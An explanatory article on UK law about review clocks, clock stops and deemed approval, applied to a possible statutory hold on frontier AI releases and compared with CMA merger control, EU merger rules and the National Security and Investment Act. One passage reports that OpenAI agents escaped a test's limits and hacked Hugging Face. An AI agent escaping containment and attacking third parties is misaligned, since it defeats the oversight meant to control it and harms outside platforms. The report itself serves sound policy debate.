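# Time limits, clock stops and deemed approval: how long a UK regulator could hold back a frontier AI model

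## What is a regulatory hold, and can the UK place one on an AI model today?

A regulatory hold is a legal bar on taking a step while a public body reviews it. In Britain the step is most often a company takeover or the start of a regulated financial business, and statute usually limits how long the review can last. As of early December 2026, no UK body had statutory power to place a hold on the release of an AI model.

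Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and plans to release it next Monday. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models by agreement with their developers, has had access for two weeks. During a hacking exercise, the model did something the testers had not expected, and they want another month to find out whether it could do the same to a real company's network. They can ask the developer to wait, but if it refuses, the model will still be released on Monday.

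Without a time limit, a slow or nervous regulator could keep a model off the market until newer models had overtaken it. A law that gave the testers a month would have to specify when the month begins, whether it can be extended, and what happens if the testers have no answer by the end.

### The four parts of a review clock

Any time-limited review has four parts: the event that starts the clock, the time limit, the rules for stopping the clock or extending the limit, and the default outcome, which is what the law says happens if the limit passes without a decision.

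The clock usually starts when the regulator accepts a filing as complete, not when the developer submits it. Lawyers call an accepted filing a complete notification. The two sides may spend weeks beforehand on talks and draft filings, a stage known as pre-notification. For an AI model, Parliament or the regulator would have to decide what a complete notification must contain. It would certainly include access to the model, and perhaps the developer's own test results and the safeguards it plans to release with the model. Developers can keep adjusting those safeguards until shortly before release, so a regulator that accepted an early version might end up testing something different from the final product.

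Statutes often set the length in working days, which exclude weekends and public holidays. Five working days span about seven calendar days, so 30 working days are about 42 calendar days, or six weeks. Public holidays lengthen this. In England and Wales, a limit of ten working days whose first day is Monday 21 December 2026 ends on Wednesday 6 January 2027 instead of Friday 1 January, because Christmas Day, the substitute Monday holiday for Boxing Day, and New Year's Day do not count.

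A clock stop is a rule under which days do not count towards the time limit, usually while the regulator waits for information. An extension adds days to the limit, by the regulator's decision or by agreement with the applicant. Clock stops prevent an applicant from using up the time by answering slowly, but they also give a regulator that is running late a reason to ask more questions.

These rules can affect the wait more than the stated limit does. Suppose the law set a limit of 30 working days, or six weeks, for the model above. After the developer files, the regulator takes ten working days to accept the filing as complete, which starts the clock. Partway through, the regulator asks for more test logs, and the clock stops for the ten working days the developer needs to produce them. Near the end, the regulator extends the limit by 15 working days. The developer waits 65 working days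 in total, or 13 weeks.

Statutes also differ in what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Under deemed approval, the law treats the application as approved once time runs out, so the developer may release the model with legal clearance even though the regulator never finished testing it. Under deemed refusal, the law treats the application as refused, which keeps the model off the market but gives the developer a decision to appeal against. Under a lapse, the hold ends without an approval. The developer may release the model, and the regulator can still act later if the tests turn out badly. Some statutes set no default and leave the consequences to the courts.

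### Testing by agreement

AISI has no power to hold back a model, so no such time limit applies to it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, told MPs that AISI dates from 2023 and has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). He also said that government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that AISI found two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, but a finding like that does not legally prevent a release.

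*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It finds that, because cooperation is voluntary, testers cannot count on seeing a new model before its launch or on hearing about incidents, and nothing ensures a response when officials and a developer disagree about how safe a model is. The model due out on Monday is an example of the last gap. The access gap matters just as much for the design of a hold, because testers cannot review a model they cannot access. A hold would partly close that gap by itself, since a developer that could not release a model without a complete notification would have a strong reason to give testers access.

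Other UK law applies to AI models mainly after release. In a Commons exchange on 20 May 2026, carried by Westminster Brief, a minister pointed to regulations that apply to AI systems at the point of use, to powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that can bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, and to "some voluntary requirements on top of that". So financial regulators oversee how a bank uses a model to assess loans, but they don't decide whether the model should have been released. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms and that no single body coordinates them.

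### What the Commons business committee proposed

*Guardrails for growth*, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, comes closest to an official British case for a hold. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The two gaps that bear most directly on release are the lack of pre-release evidence that a model is safe and the lack of any power to restrict or halt its deployment.

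A duty to produce safety evidence before release and a power to halt would together supply much of what a review clock needs. The duty would set out what a developer must file, and the power would let the reviewer act if the evidence is poor. Closing three other gaps the Committee identified would supply the rest: there is no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds of risk.

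The missing definitions may be the hardest to supply. A regulator can meet a deadline only if it knows what question it has to answer, and people who work on AI safety do not agree on the question. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If a statute required a regulator to decide within 30 working days whether a model is "safe" but set no threshold, the regulator would probably spend much of that time debating what "safe" means.

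A power to halt deployment also differs from a hold. A hold applies before the step under review and ends when the review does. A halt can come months after release, in response to a problem, and it needs no time limit because no applicant is waiting for a decision. For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, a later halt might achieve most of what a hold would, since the company can switch the service off. It does much less for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The Committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way and that such models are difficult to control afterwards, and it listed irreversible release as a separate gap. The argument for holding a model back before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, though many of their developers are far outside the UK's reach.

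The MPs looked beyond controls over release and thought five approaches might be needed together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is an alternative to a hold, because the developer chooses its own release date and is held responsible for the results. This avoids the problem of deadlines, but enforcement comes after the damage.

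### The October clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While the Committee was taking evidence, the government took a narrower step. Narayan had said on 12 October that ministers would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services, and a week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, was more alarmed, describing the clause as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

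Both descriptions can be right, because ministers often take a wide power in a bill and settle the detail later. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so Royal Assent alone would not make the scheme operational. On 18 November, a month after the amendment, the business committee wrote that the UK had no statutory framework for frontier AI.

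Inspecting a company and testing its platform are not holds, because the developer can still release and sell a model during testing unless another rule forbids it. Whether regulations made under the clause could add such a rule would depend on the wording of both. The government's public position in December makes it unlikely that ministers intended this.

Some backbenchers had wanted the same bill to go further. An amendment in May proposed an emergency shutdown for AI systems, which is also a power to stop something already running. Computer Weekly named supporters from both main parties, including Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman.

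### The argument over a legal duty to test

On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had narrowed the range, telling the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

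Reynolds's main reason, according to Constantin, was that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also argued that no single country could pass such a law alone, that much of the race is between the United States and China, and that rules are no better than a lack of them if there is no one to regulate. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his point that frontier development is concentrated in those two countries. Constantin also reported that officials worried a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American tools.

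The business committee agreed that firms based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. But Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law would apply to the sale of a model rather than to the laboratory that built it. On this view there is someone to regulate, and Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London. However, a law that works through the British market adds to the worry about access, because a developer can comply by staying out of that market.

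Ministers favour common rules if other countries adopt them too. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wanted testing before release to become the norm. That would not necessarily require a statute, so Metreweli and Reynolds may not disagree much.

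Supporters of legislation start from the weakness of voluntary promises. Opening his committee's inquiry, Byrne said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on UK AI regulation, argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that regulation at the point of use works for some problems but is already under strain, and that the underlying models need safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment. The human rights committee found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their models, although those businesses are often worse placed to spot a risk. Its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for new legislation and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to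 address severe human rights risks* (2026).

Two of the incidents that campaigners cite are weaker evidence for a hold than they appear. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that incident. It is a fair question, but the agents were still being tested when they escaped, and a bar on release does not stop a model from causing harm before it is released. The business committee treated internal deployment and containment as a separate gap for the same reason. In the May exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing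 over three million sexualised images. That does show the limits of analysis without the power to act on it, but a hold would have helped only if the testers had been looking for that harm and had known, before the deadline, how much of it was too much.

A duty to test is also separate from a hold, though the two were conflated in the December argument. Parliament could require every developer to submit its model for testing and still let it release the model the next morning. Most people calling for a law have asked for mandatory testing. A hold would also make developers wait before release, so it would need a deadline.

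## How long can the CMA hold up a merger?

The Enterprise Act 2002 sets a separate time limit for each stage of a merger review by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. Together, the limits come to about 17 months, including the extensions the CMA can grant itself. Clock stops and talks before the formal filing fall outside this total and can add many months in a difficult case.

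The CMA has to decide whether a merger would cause a "substantial lessening of competition" in a UK market. According to its procedural guide, *Mergers* (2025), the CMA looks for a realistic prospect of that harm at phase 1. If it finds one, it must normally refer the merger to phase 2, where a group of independent experts decides whether the harm is more likely than not. Phase 1 has a lower threshold and a shorter time limit, and most mergers never reach phase 2.

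### What stops the companies from closing the deal

Most companies have no duty to notify the CMA of a merger, and the Act does not automatically stop them from completing one during phase 1. They usually wait anyway, because the CMA can refer a completed merger to phase 2 for up to four months after completion, or longer if an extension applies, and the buyer may then have to sell what it bought. Many contracts therefore make completion conditional on clearance. The CMA can also make separate orders against integrating the businesses. This works because companies can usually undo a merger, at a cost, whereas nobody can undo an open-weight release.

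An automatic bar begins only at phase 2, and only for planned mergers. Under section 78, the companies involved and their affiliates may not acquire shares in one another without the CMA's consent until the case is "finally determined". The Act's explanatory notes call this an automatic prohibition, but it covers only shares, so a purchase of factories or contracts falls outside it. Section 79 also excludes shares that a buyer acquires under an obligation, even a conditional one, that it took on before the CMA published the reference. On that wording, a buyer who signed the deal before phase 2 could complete it without breaching section 78, and the CMA would have to rely on its separate orders.

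The bar applies outside the UK only to UK nationals, UK companies and anyone carrying on business in the UK. Byrne's argument about AI depends on the same kind of link to the UK market.

### The statutory timetable

For phase 1, section 34ZA gives the CMA 40 working days to decide whether to refer the merger. The count begins on the first working day after the CMA gives notice that it has accepted the companies' filing or, if they have not filed, tells them that it has enough information to start. In a few cases ministers issue an intervention notice because a public interest, such as the stability of the financial system, is at stake. The CMA may then extend phase 1 once, by up to 20 working days.

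If the CMA decides that a merger needs phase 2, the companies can try to avoid it by offering binding commitments, such as selling one of the overlapping businesses. Under section 73A, they have five working days to make an offer. The CMA must say by the tenth working day whether it might accept, and must decide by the fiftieth. It can extend that final deadline by up to 40 working days for special reasons, so this stage can last 90 working days, more than twice as long as phase 1.

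Phase 2 lasts 24 weeks from the date of the reference. Under section 39, the CMA can extend it once, by up to eight weeks, if there are special reasons why it cannot finish in time. The extension can be up to 11 weeks in fast-track cases, where the companies have asked to go straight to phase 2. They can ask at any time before phase 1 ends, even before its clock has started, and the CMA can accept the request without first finding a realistic prospect of harm. Since January 2025 the CMA and the companies have also been able to agree a longer extension, for which the Act sets no maximum.

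If the phase 2 report finds that the merger would harm competition, the CMA has 12 weeks under section 41A to accept commitments or make an order to remedy the harm. It can extend this period once, by up to six weeks, for special reasons.

The table shows the longest ordinary case, with no agreed extensions, clock stops or ministerial intervention. It assumes that the companies offer commitments after phase 1, and that the CMA takes all the time it is allowed to consider them, then rejects them and refers the merger.

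| Stage | Provision | Basic limit | Longest extension | Longest total in calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Section 34ZA | 40 working days | None | 56 |
| Commitments offered after phase 1 | Section 73A | 50 working days | 40 working days | 126 |
| Phase 2 | Section 39 | 24 weeks | 8 weeks | 224 |
| Final remedies | Section 41A | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 126 |
| Total | | | | 532 |

Public holidays would add a few days to the first two rows. If the companies offer nothing after phase 1, the total falls to 406 days, plus the short gap before the reference. If the CMA also uses no extensions, it falls to 308 days. A merger that the CMA clears at phase 1 waits at most 56 days once the clock is running.

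Ministers can shorten these basic limits by order but cannot raise them above the figures in the table. Section 34ZC sets this rule for phase 1, and the Act has similar rules for the later stages. A regulator that kept running late would have to ask Parliament for more time.

### Stopping the clock

The CMA can demand documents, information or a witness by serving a formal notice under section 109. If one of the merging companies fails to comply, section 34ZB lets the CMA extend phase 1 until it has a satisfactory answer or cancels the extension. Similar rules apply to phase 2 and to both remedies stages, and the Act sets no maximum length for these extensions.

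Suppose a company owes the CMA a set of internal emails on working day 10 of phase 1 and sends them 15 working days late. If the CMA publishes the extension on the due date, the phase 1 limit moves from day 40 to day 55. The CMA can extend the limit for a failure "with or without a reasonable excuse". If the company is late on two requests at the same time, the CMA counts the overlapping days only once.

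The clock-stop rule covers the merging companies, anyone who owns or controls them, and their officers, employees and agents. The clock keeps running if a rival or customer ignores the CMA, even though their evidence may matter just as much. The CMA therefore has to plan around delays by outsiders rather than pass them on to the merging companies.

The CMA has considerable control over clock stops because it decides what to ask for, when the answer is due and whether the answer is good enough. But it can't stop the clock without a formal notice and a failure to comply, so it can't do so just because its staff need longer to read what they already have. Under section 37, changing the terms of a phase 2 reference doesn't alter the deadline either.

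In a planned merger, the companies can themselves ask for a pause at the start of phase 2. If they ask within three weeks of the reference, and the CMA reasonably believes that they might abandon the deal, it can exclude up to three weeks from its 24-week limit. This gives the companies time to decide whether the deal is worth a long investigation, and keeps the CMA from using up its 24 weeks on a deal that may be abandoned.

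### The weeks before phase 1

None of these limits covers pre-notification. Companies accept it partly because the CMA's notice starts the clock, which leaves them little choice. It can also help them, because a CMA team that already understands the business has a better chance of clearing the deal within 40 working days.

In 2025 the CMA undertook to limit pre-notification. According to the law firm Ashurst, it said this stage would "typically" take no more than 40 working days, down from an average of 65. Davis Polk (2025), another law firm, put the earlier average at about 70. At 65 working days, companies waited about 13 weeks before phase 1 could begin. Even if the CMA meets its new target, the talks can take eight weeks, as long as phase 1 itself.

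The target period starts when the CMA sends a process letter, so earlier contact does not count. The target also has no legal force. The CMA noted in its consultation that the changes needed no new legislation, and its guidance allows it to depart from its usual approach where it has a reasonable justification. If the CMA takes 60 working days, the companies can complain, but the delay does not automatically clear or block the merger.

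A regulator can easily introduce a target like this and then fail to meet it. A similar gap in an AI law would be serious, because much of the work of giving testers access to a model and agreeing what to test could happen before the regulator accepted the filing.

### The reforms announced in 2026

The government wants to change the statutory process too. On 20 January 2026 it published a consultation that proposed abolishing the panel of independent experts who decide phase 2 cases, as Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* describes. Committees of the CMA's board would decide those cases instead. In its response, the CMA supported the "vast majority" of the proposals.

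The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech in May. Menon (2026) reported in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill* that the bill would give the CMA's board a role in merger decisions. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it would also clarify which mergers the CMA is likely to review and bring "more flexibility" to the process, which could equally mean longer or shorter time limits.

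An announcement in a King's Speech does not change the law, and Norton Rose Fulbright noted at the time that the government had not yet published its formal response to the consultation. Paul Weiss wrote in *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* that most of the major changes were unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026, so they were very unlikely to be in force in early December. The limits described here are still the ones to use, including the 24 weeks for phase 2, which had no amendments outstanding in August.

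### Vodafone and Three, day by day

Vodafone's merger of its UK mobile business with CK Hutchison's Three shows how these stages add up. Companies rarely publish the date of their first approach to the CMA, so the nearest public starting point is the deal's announcement on 14 June 2023.

The CMA started phase 1 on 26 January 2024, 226 days later. It used the full 40 working days and announced on 22 March that the deal could harm competition. On 4 April it referred the merger to phase 2, which gave it until 18 September. It later extended that deadline to 12 October, and then by eight weeks to 7 December. It published its final report on 5 December 2024, two days before the deadline, and allowed the merger subject to binding commitments on network investment and prices.

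From announcement to decision, the companies waited 540 days:

| Period | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| Announcement to the start of phase 1 | 226 |
| Phase 1 | 56 |
| Phase 1 decision to reference | 13 |
| Phase 2 | 245 |
| Total | 540 |

The first extension, of 24 days, was probably at least partly a clock stop for a late answer, because extensions by agreement did not exist until 2025 and the pause for companies considering abandoning the merger cannot exceed 21 days. The second was the single eight-week extension for special reasons.

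About 42% of the wait came before any statutory limit applied. The CMA was not necessarily responsible for all of that time, since the companies also had to prepare their filing. The statutory limits add up to about ten months from the start of phase 1 to the phase 2 report, even with the eight-week extension, but the companies waited nearly 18 months from the announcement to the report. They completed the merger on 31 May 2025, almost six months later.

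### What happens if the CMA misses a deadline

The Act has no general rule that a late decision counts as clearance. The result depends on which deadline the CMA misses.

If phase 1 expires without a decision, section 33 bars the CMA from referring a planned merger to phase 2, and a matching bar covers completed mergers. The CMA cannot accept commitments instead, because it can do so only after finding that it has a duty to refer. The fast track is also unavailable, because the companies must request it before phase 1 ends. Section 42 also prevents ministers from issuing an ordinary public interest intervention notice once this bar applies.

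This outcome is almost as good as approval for the companies, but these provisions do not treat the merger as approved, and the companies receive no decision finding it harmless. It also differs from an ordinary lapse because the CMA can no longer take that deal to phase 2.

If the CMA misses the deadline for deciding on commitments, the companies would probably still face phase 2. The CMA has by then made its phase 1 decision on time, so the bar on referring a merger after a missed phase 1 deadline does not apply. The wording of section 34ZA also preserves the CMA's power to refer the merger if it ends up accepting no commitments.

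If the CMA doesn't publish its phase 2 report within the time limit, the case lapses. Section 79 treats it as "finally determined", and the automatic bar on buying shares ends. Under section 41, the CMA has a duty to impose remedies only if it published its report in time, so a report even a day late would give it no basis for a remedy under that section, even if it found serious harm to competition. It is less clear whether the CMA could refer the same deal again. Section 33 rules out a reference for a planned merger that the CMA has already dealt with as a completed one, but it has no equivalent words for a second reference under section 33 itself.

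The companies benefit if the CMA is late in deciding whether a merger is harmful, but not if it publishes its phase 2 report on time, finds harm and then fails to settle remedies within the 12 or 18 weeks. Under section 79 the case ends only when the CMA accepts a commitment, makes an order or decides to do neither. If it does none of these, the bar on share purchases continues past the deadline, and the companies would have to ask a court to make the CMA decide.

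That is a reasonable way to divide the risk of delay, and it would carry over to AI. A regulator that found a dangerous capability on time but was slow to agree safeguards with the developer would not have to allow the model's release.

### Deemed clearance in the European Union

The EU's rule is simpler and stricter on the regulator. Under Article 7 of the EU Merger Regulation, companies may not complete a merger covered by the regulation until the European Commission has cleared it. The Commission has 25 working days for its first phase, or 35 if the companies offer commitments or a member state asks to take over the case. The second phase lasts 90 working days and can be extended to 125. The two phases can therefore take up to 160 working days, or about 32 weeks, not counting any clock stops.

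If the Commission misses the deadline in either phase, Article 10(6) deems the merger compatible with the common market, which means it is cleared. This deemed approval gives the Commission a strong reason to avoid running out of time, and one way to do that is to stop the clock. The Regulation allows this when the Commission has had to demand information by formal decision because of circumstances for which one of the companies is responsible.

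Omya, a Swiss producer of calcium carbonate, a mineral used in paper-making, challenged a clock stop of this kind. The Commission was reviewing Omya's purchase of a business from the American company J.M. Huber. In March 2006 it demanded corrected data, which suspended the time limit. Omya argued that the Commission did not need the information and was using the request to get more time.

The EU's Court of First Instance rejected Omya's challenge in 2009 (*Omya v Commission*, T-145/06). The test was whether the Commission could reasonably have believed it needed the information when it made the request, so a request did not become invalid just because the answer later proved unimportant. The Commission could also require a company to correct errors that might significantly affect its assessment. The burden on the company still had to be proportionate.

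The *Omya* judgment gives regulators wide discretion to request information. A company has to show that the request was unreasonable at the time, which is hard when only the regulator knows how its analysis is going. If a regulator asked an AI developer for another set of test logs two days before deemed approval, the developer might suspect a delaying tactic, but a court applying *Omya* would ask only whether the testers could reasonably have thought they needed the logs.

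### The five-working-day wait for large digital firms

The shortest automatic hold in UK merger control applies to a few technology companies that the CMA has designated as having strategic market status under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. This status means that a firm has entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA gave it to Google and Apple in October 2025.

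According to the CMA's guidance, Chapter 5 of Part 1 of the 2024 Act requires a designated firm to report certain deals to the CMA before completing them. The duty applies to deals worth at least £25 million that have a link to the UK and take the firm's stake in the target past 15%, 25% or 50%. The CMA has five working days to say whether the report contains enough information. If the report does, the firm must wait another five working days before completing the deal.

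The CMA uses the wait to decide whether to open a merger investigation or make an order that keeps the businesses separate. If it does neither, the firm can complete the deal without its approval, but the CMA can still investigate afterwards within its usual time limits. If the first report is good enough, the firm waits at most ten working days.

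## How long can ministers hold up a deal on national security grounds?

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers fixed review periods that add up to 105 working days, or about 147 calendar days. The wait can be longer because the Act doesn't cap clock stops or extensions that the buyer agrees to. In the year to March 2026, deals that ended with conditions or a block took a median of 122 working days, or about 24 weeks, from filing to decision, according to *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) by the law firm Clifford Chance.

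Ministers review deals for risks to national security, and some deals also face a competition review. Under the Act, the Secretary of State makes the decisions and the Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office runs the process. A buyer must notify the unit before its shares or votes in a company rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%, if the company works in any of 17 sensitive sectors. AI is one of them, so the Act already affects who may buy an AI developer in Britain, though not when that developer may release a model. Buyers and sellers can also choose to notify other deals, including purchases of assets such as source code or algorithms.

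This hold is stricter than the CMA's. Under section 13, if a buyer completes a deal that needed approval without getting it, the deal is void, with no legal effect. The bar on completion therefore applies before the buyer has filed anything. Deals outside the mandatory sectors have no automatic bar, but once ministers have called one in for a full assessment, they can make an interim order that forbids completion.

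### From filing to final decision

The first wait, for officials to accept or reject a notification, has no fixed length. They must decide "as soon as reasonably practicable", and can reject a notification that contains too little information for ministers to decide whether to call the deal in. The median time to accept a mandatory notification rose from seven working days in 2024-25 to 11 in 2025-26, according to the law firm Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The number of notifications awaiting acceptance or rejection rose from 33 to 78.

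Once officials accept a notification, section 14 gives ministers 30 working days to clear the deal or issue a call-in notice, which opens the full assessment. Requests for information do not stop this first clock. The assessment has an initial period of 30 working days, which ministers can extend by another 45. After that, it can continue only if the buyer agrees in writing to a further voluntary period.

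| Stage | Working days | Running total | Total in calendar days | What ministers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the notification | 30 | 30 | 42 | An accepted notification |
| Initial period | 30 | 60 | 84 | Reasonable suspicion of a risk |
| Additional period | 45 | 105 | 147 | Reasonable belief in a risk |
| Voluntary period | As agreed | No maximum | No maximum | A risk on the balance of probabilities, and the buyer's agreement |

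The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) excludes bank holidays in any part of the UK from its count of working days, so St Andrew's Day, a bank holiday only in Scotland, adds a day to the timetable for a deal between two London companies. The total time is a day shorter if ministers call the deal in on the last day of the review, because that day is also the first day of the initial period.

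### A legal test that rises with each extension

The Secretary of State can call in a deal if they reasonably suspect that it "may give rise" to a risk. To add the 45 days under section 23, the minister must reasonably believe that the deal has created or would create a risk, and reasonably consider that the extra time is needed to assess it. For a voluntary period, the minister must be satisfied "on the balance of probabilities" (that it is more likely than not) that the deal has created or would create a risk.

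Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy a company that makes sensors for drones. Officials suspect that one of the fund's investors has links to a hostile army, but they can't trace the links. Their suspicion may be enough to call the deal in. If they still have only a suspicion at the end of the initial period, they may not have grounds for another 45 days.

Ministers can use the additional period to assess the deal, but they can agree a voluntary period only to consider whether to make a final order or what it should contain. A final order blocks a deal or attaches conditions to it. To make one, ministers must meet the same balance of probabilities test, and the terms must be necessary and proportionate. A minister who is still unsure after 75 days whether a risk exists therefore has no basis for an order and cannot get more time, even if the buyer agrees.

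The CMA's special reasons for extending phase 2, by contrast, can exist whether or not the evidence points to harm.

When a Commons committee examined the bill on 8 December 2020, Chi Onwurah, then a shadow business minister, asked how the three tests differed and whether a tighter test at each step would leave a new and untried unit enough room for robust reviews (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 23*, 2020). Nadhim Zahawi, the minister, went through the tests for the two extensions and said that the Secretary of State could not extend a review just because it was convenient. He did not explain how much more evidence a belief needs than a suspicion.

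Onwurah worried that voluntary periods might let ministers extend reviews without limit and become routine, but also that buyers might refuse them and leave ministers without enough time. She proposed an amendment removing the need for the buyer's consent, mainly to make the government explain itself. Zahawi replied that businesses had to know when to expect a decision, so any extension beyond 75 working days should need the buyer's agreement. The committee rejected the amendment by ten votes to five. Onwurah also pointed out that the CMA had no voluntary extension, which was true until 2025.

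Another Labour MP, Matt Western, doubted that a company desperate for investment would agree to wait. But the Act requires the buyer's agreement, and the company that needs the money is only notified of the extension. The buyer also has a strong reason to agree, because by that stage the minister has concluded that the deal probably creates a risk. A buyer that refuses more time may face a block instead of conditions it could have negotiated.

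Voluntary periods have not become routine. Ministers and buyers agreed three in 2023-24, two in 2024-25 and three in 2025-26.

### Stopping the clock with a notice

Ministers can also gain time without meeting the test for an extension. During the assessment, they can demand information through an information notice or summon a witness through an attendance notice. Under section 24, the clock stops on the day ministers tell the parties that they have issued the notice. It restarts the day after ministers confirm that the recipient has complied or that the deadline in the notice has passed, whichever comes first. The Act doesn't limit how many notices ministers can issue or how many days the notices can add in total.

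Unlike the CMA's clock, the national security clock stops before anyone has missed a deadline, so even a buyer that answers promptly waits longer. A buyer cannot stop the clock indefinitely by ignoring the notice, because the clock restarts once the deadline has passed, but ignoring it may be an offence.

The Cabinet Office says the pause applies to requests made to the parties to the deal, but the wording of section 24 is wider and seems to cover a notice to a customer or supplier too. Ministers must state the purpose of each notice, and the demand must be proportionate to how they will use the answer, but they don't need to believe that the deal creates a risk.

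In the sensor company example, ministers tell the parties on the 11th working day from the call-in notice that they have sent the fund an information notice about its investors, with two weeks to reply. The fund replies on day 18, and ministers confirm on day 20 that the reply is complete. Days 11 to 20 do not count, including the time officials spent checking the reply, so the initial period ends on day 40 instead of day 30.

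The reply persuades ministers that the deal would create a risk, so they use the additional period, which is due to run from day 41 to day 85. On day 61, they announce an attendance notice for the company's chief engineer, and on day 75 they confirm that the engineer has given evidence. Another 15 days therefore don't count, and the deadline moves to day 100. The two notices have extended a 75-day assessment to 100 working days, or 20 weeks. Including 30 working days for the earlier review and 11 for acceptance, the fund waits about 28 weeks without having agreed to any extension.

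Clock stops therefore weaken the rising legal test. A minister who has only a suspicion cannot add 45 days, but can send another notice if there is something relevant left to ask. In the same committee sitting, the Labour MP Alan Whitehead spoke for an amendment requiring the government to report how many notices it issued, how many days they took and how many deals they affected, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security and Investment Bill (Ninth sitting) Debate* (2020).

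### Times actually taken in 2025-26

The government published its latest annual report on 14 July 2026 (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, *It's that time of the year again*, 2026). The table compares the report's main figures, as summarised by Dechert and in Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), with those of the year before.

| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
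| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Additional periods used | 21 | 18 |
| Voluntary periods agreed | 2 | 3 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |

Most deals never reach the full assessment. Ministers finished reviewing 1,220 notified deals in 2025-26 and called in 54 of them, or 4.4%. They also called in six deals that nobody had notified. Of the nine final orders, eight allowed the deal to go ahead with conditions and one blocked it.

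Ministers always met the 30-working-day limit on the first review, but often only just. The median call-in came 29 working days after they accepted a mandatory notification and 30 after they accepted a voluntary one. The low threshold for a call-in may partly explain this, since officials who still have doubts on day 29 can call the deal in and keep working on it.

The government measures the time after that in two ways. Statutory working days are those that count towards the limit. Calendar working days also include days when the clock was stopped, but not weekends or bank holidays. Travers Smith calls the second measure "calendar days", which makes the waits look shorter than they were. The last column of the next table converts it into ordinary calendar days.

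| Median time in 2025-26 | Statutory working days | Calendar working days | Approximate calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-in to clearance | 24 | 47 | 66 |
| Call-in to final order | 69 | 97 | 136 |
| Filing to final order | 99 | 122 | 171 |

For deals that ministers called in and then cleared, roughly half the working days did not count towards any limit. The median clearance took 24 statutory days in both years, but the total time rose from 40 working days to 47. Paul Weiss also noted in *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* that the government was using information requests more often.

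Ministers may have used fewer additional periods partly because officials who get more time through notices have less need for a formal extension. Dechert suggested that the government had become more confident of finishing within 30 days, or that companies were filing fuller notifications. The medians cannot show which explanation is right.

Most called-in deals are fully assessed within 30 working days, as Zahawi told the committee in 2020 they would be. Deals in which ministers intervene usually take longer, and all 17 final orders in 2024-25 came after an additional period.

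### If ministers never decide

Section 26 requires the Secretary of State to make a final order or give a final notification before the assessment period ends. A final notification confirms that ministers will take no further action. Ministers can make a final order only "during the assessment period". The Act does not specify what happens if they do neither, and it contains no provision for deemed approval or refusal.

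If the time limit expires before ministers act, a deal that requires approval is not approved automatically, and the buyer still cannot lawfully complete it. Under section 13, ministers can approve a deal only by notifying the buyer after the first review that they will take no further action, making a final order that allows the deal, or giving a final notification.

The same is true if ministers miss the 30-day limit on the first review. They could probably still call the deal in after that, because section 2's deadlines for call-in notices apply only to deals that have already taken place.

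Ministers can give only one call-in notice for each deal, unless false or misleading information affected their decision. If they let the assessment period run out, they cannot simply begin another, and a court might have to decide whether a late final order was valid. A late clearance would be easier to defend, because the words "during the assessment period" limit only the power to make an order.

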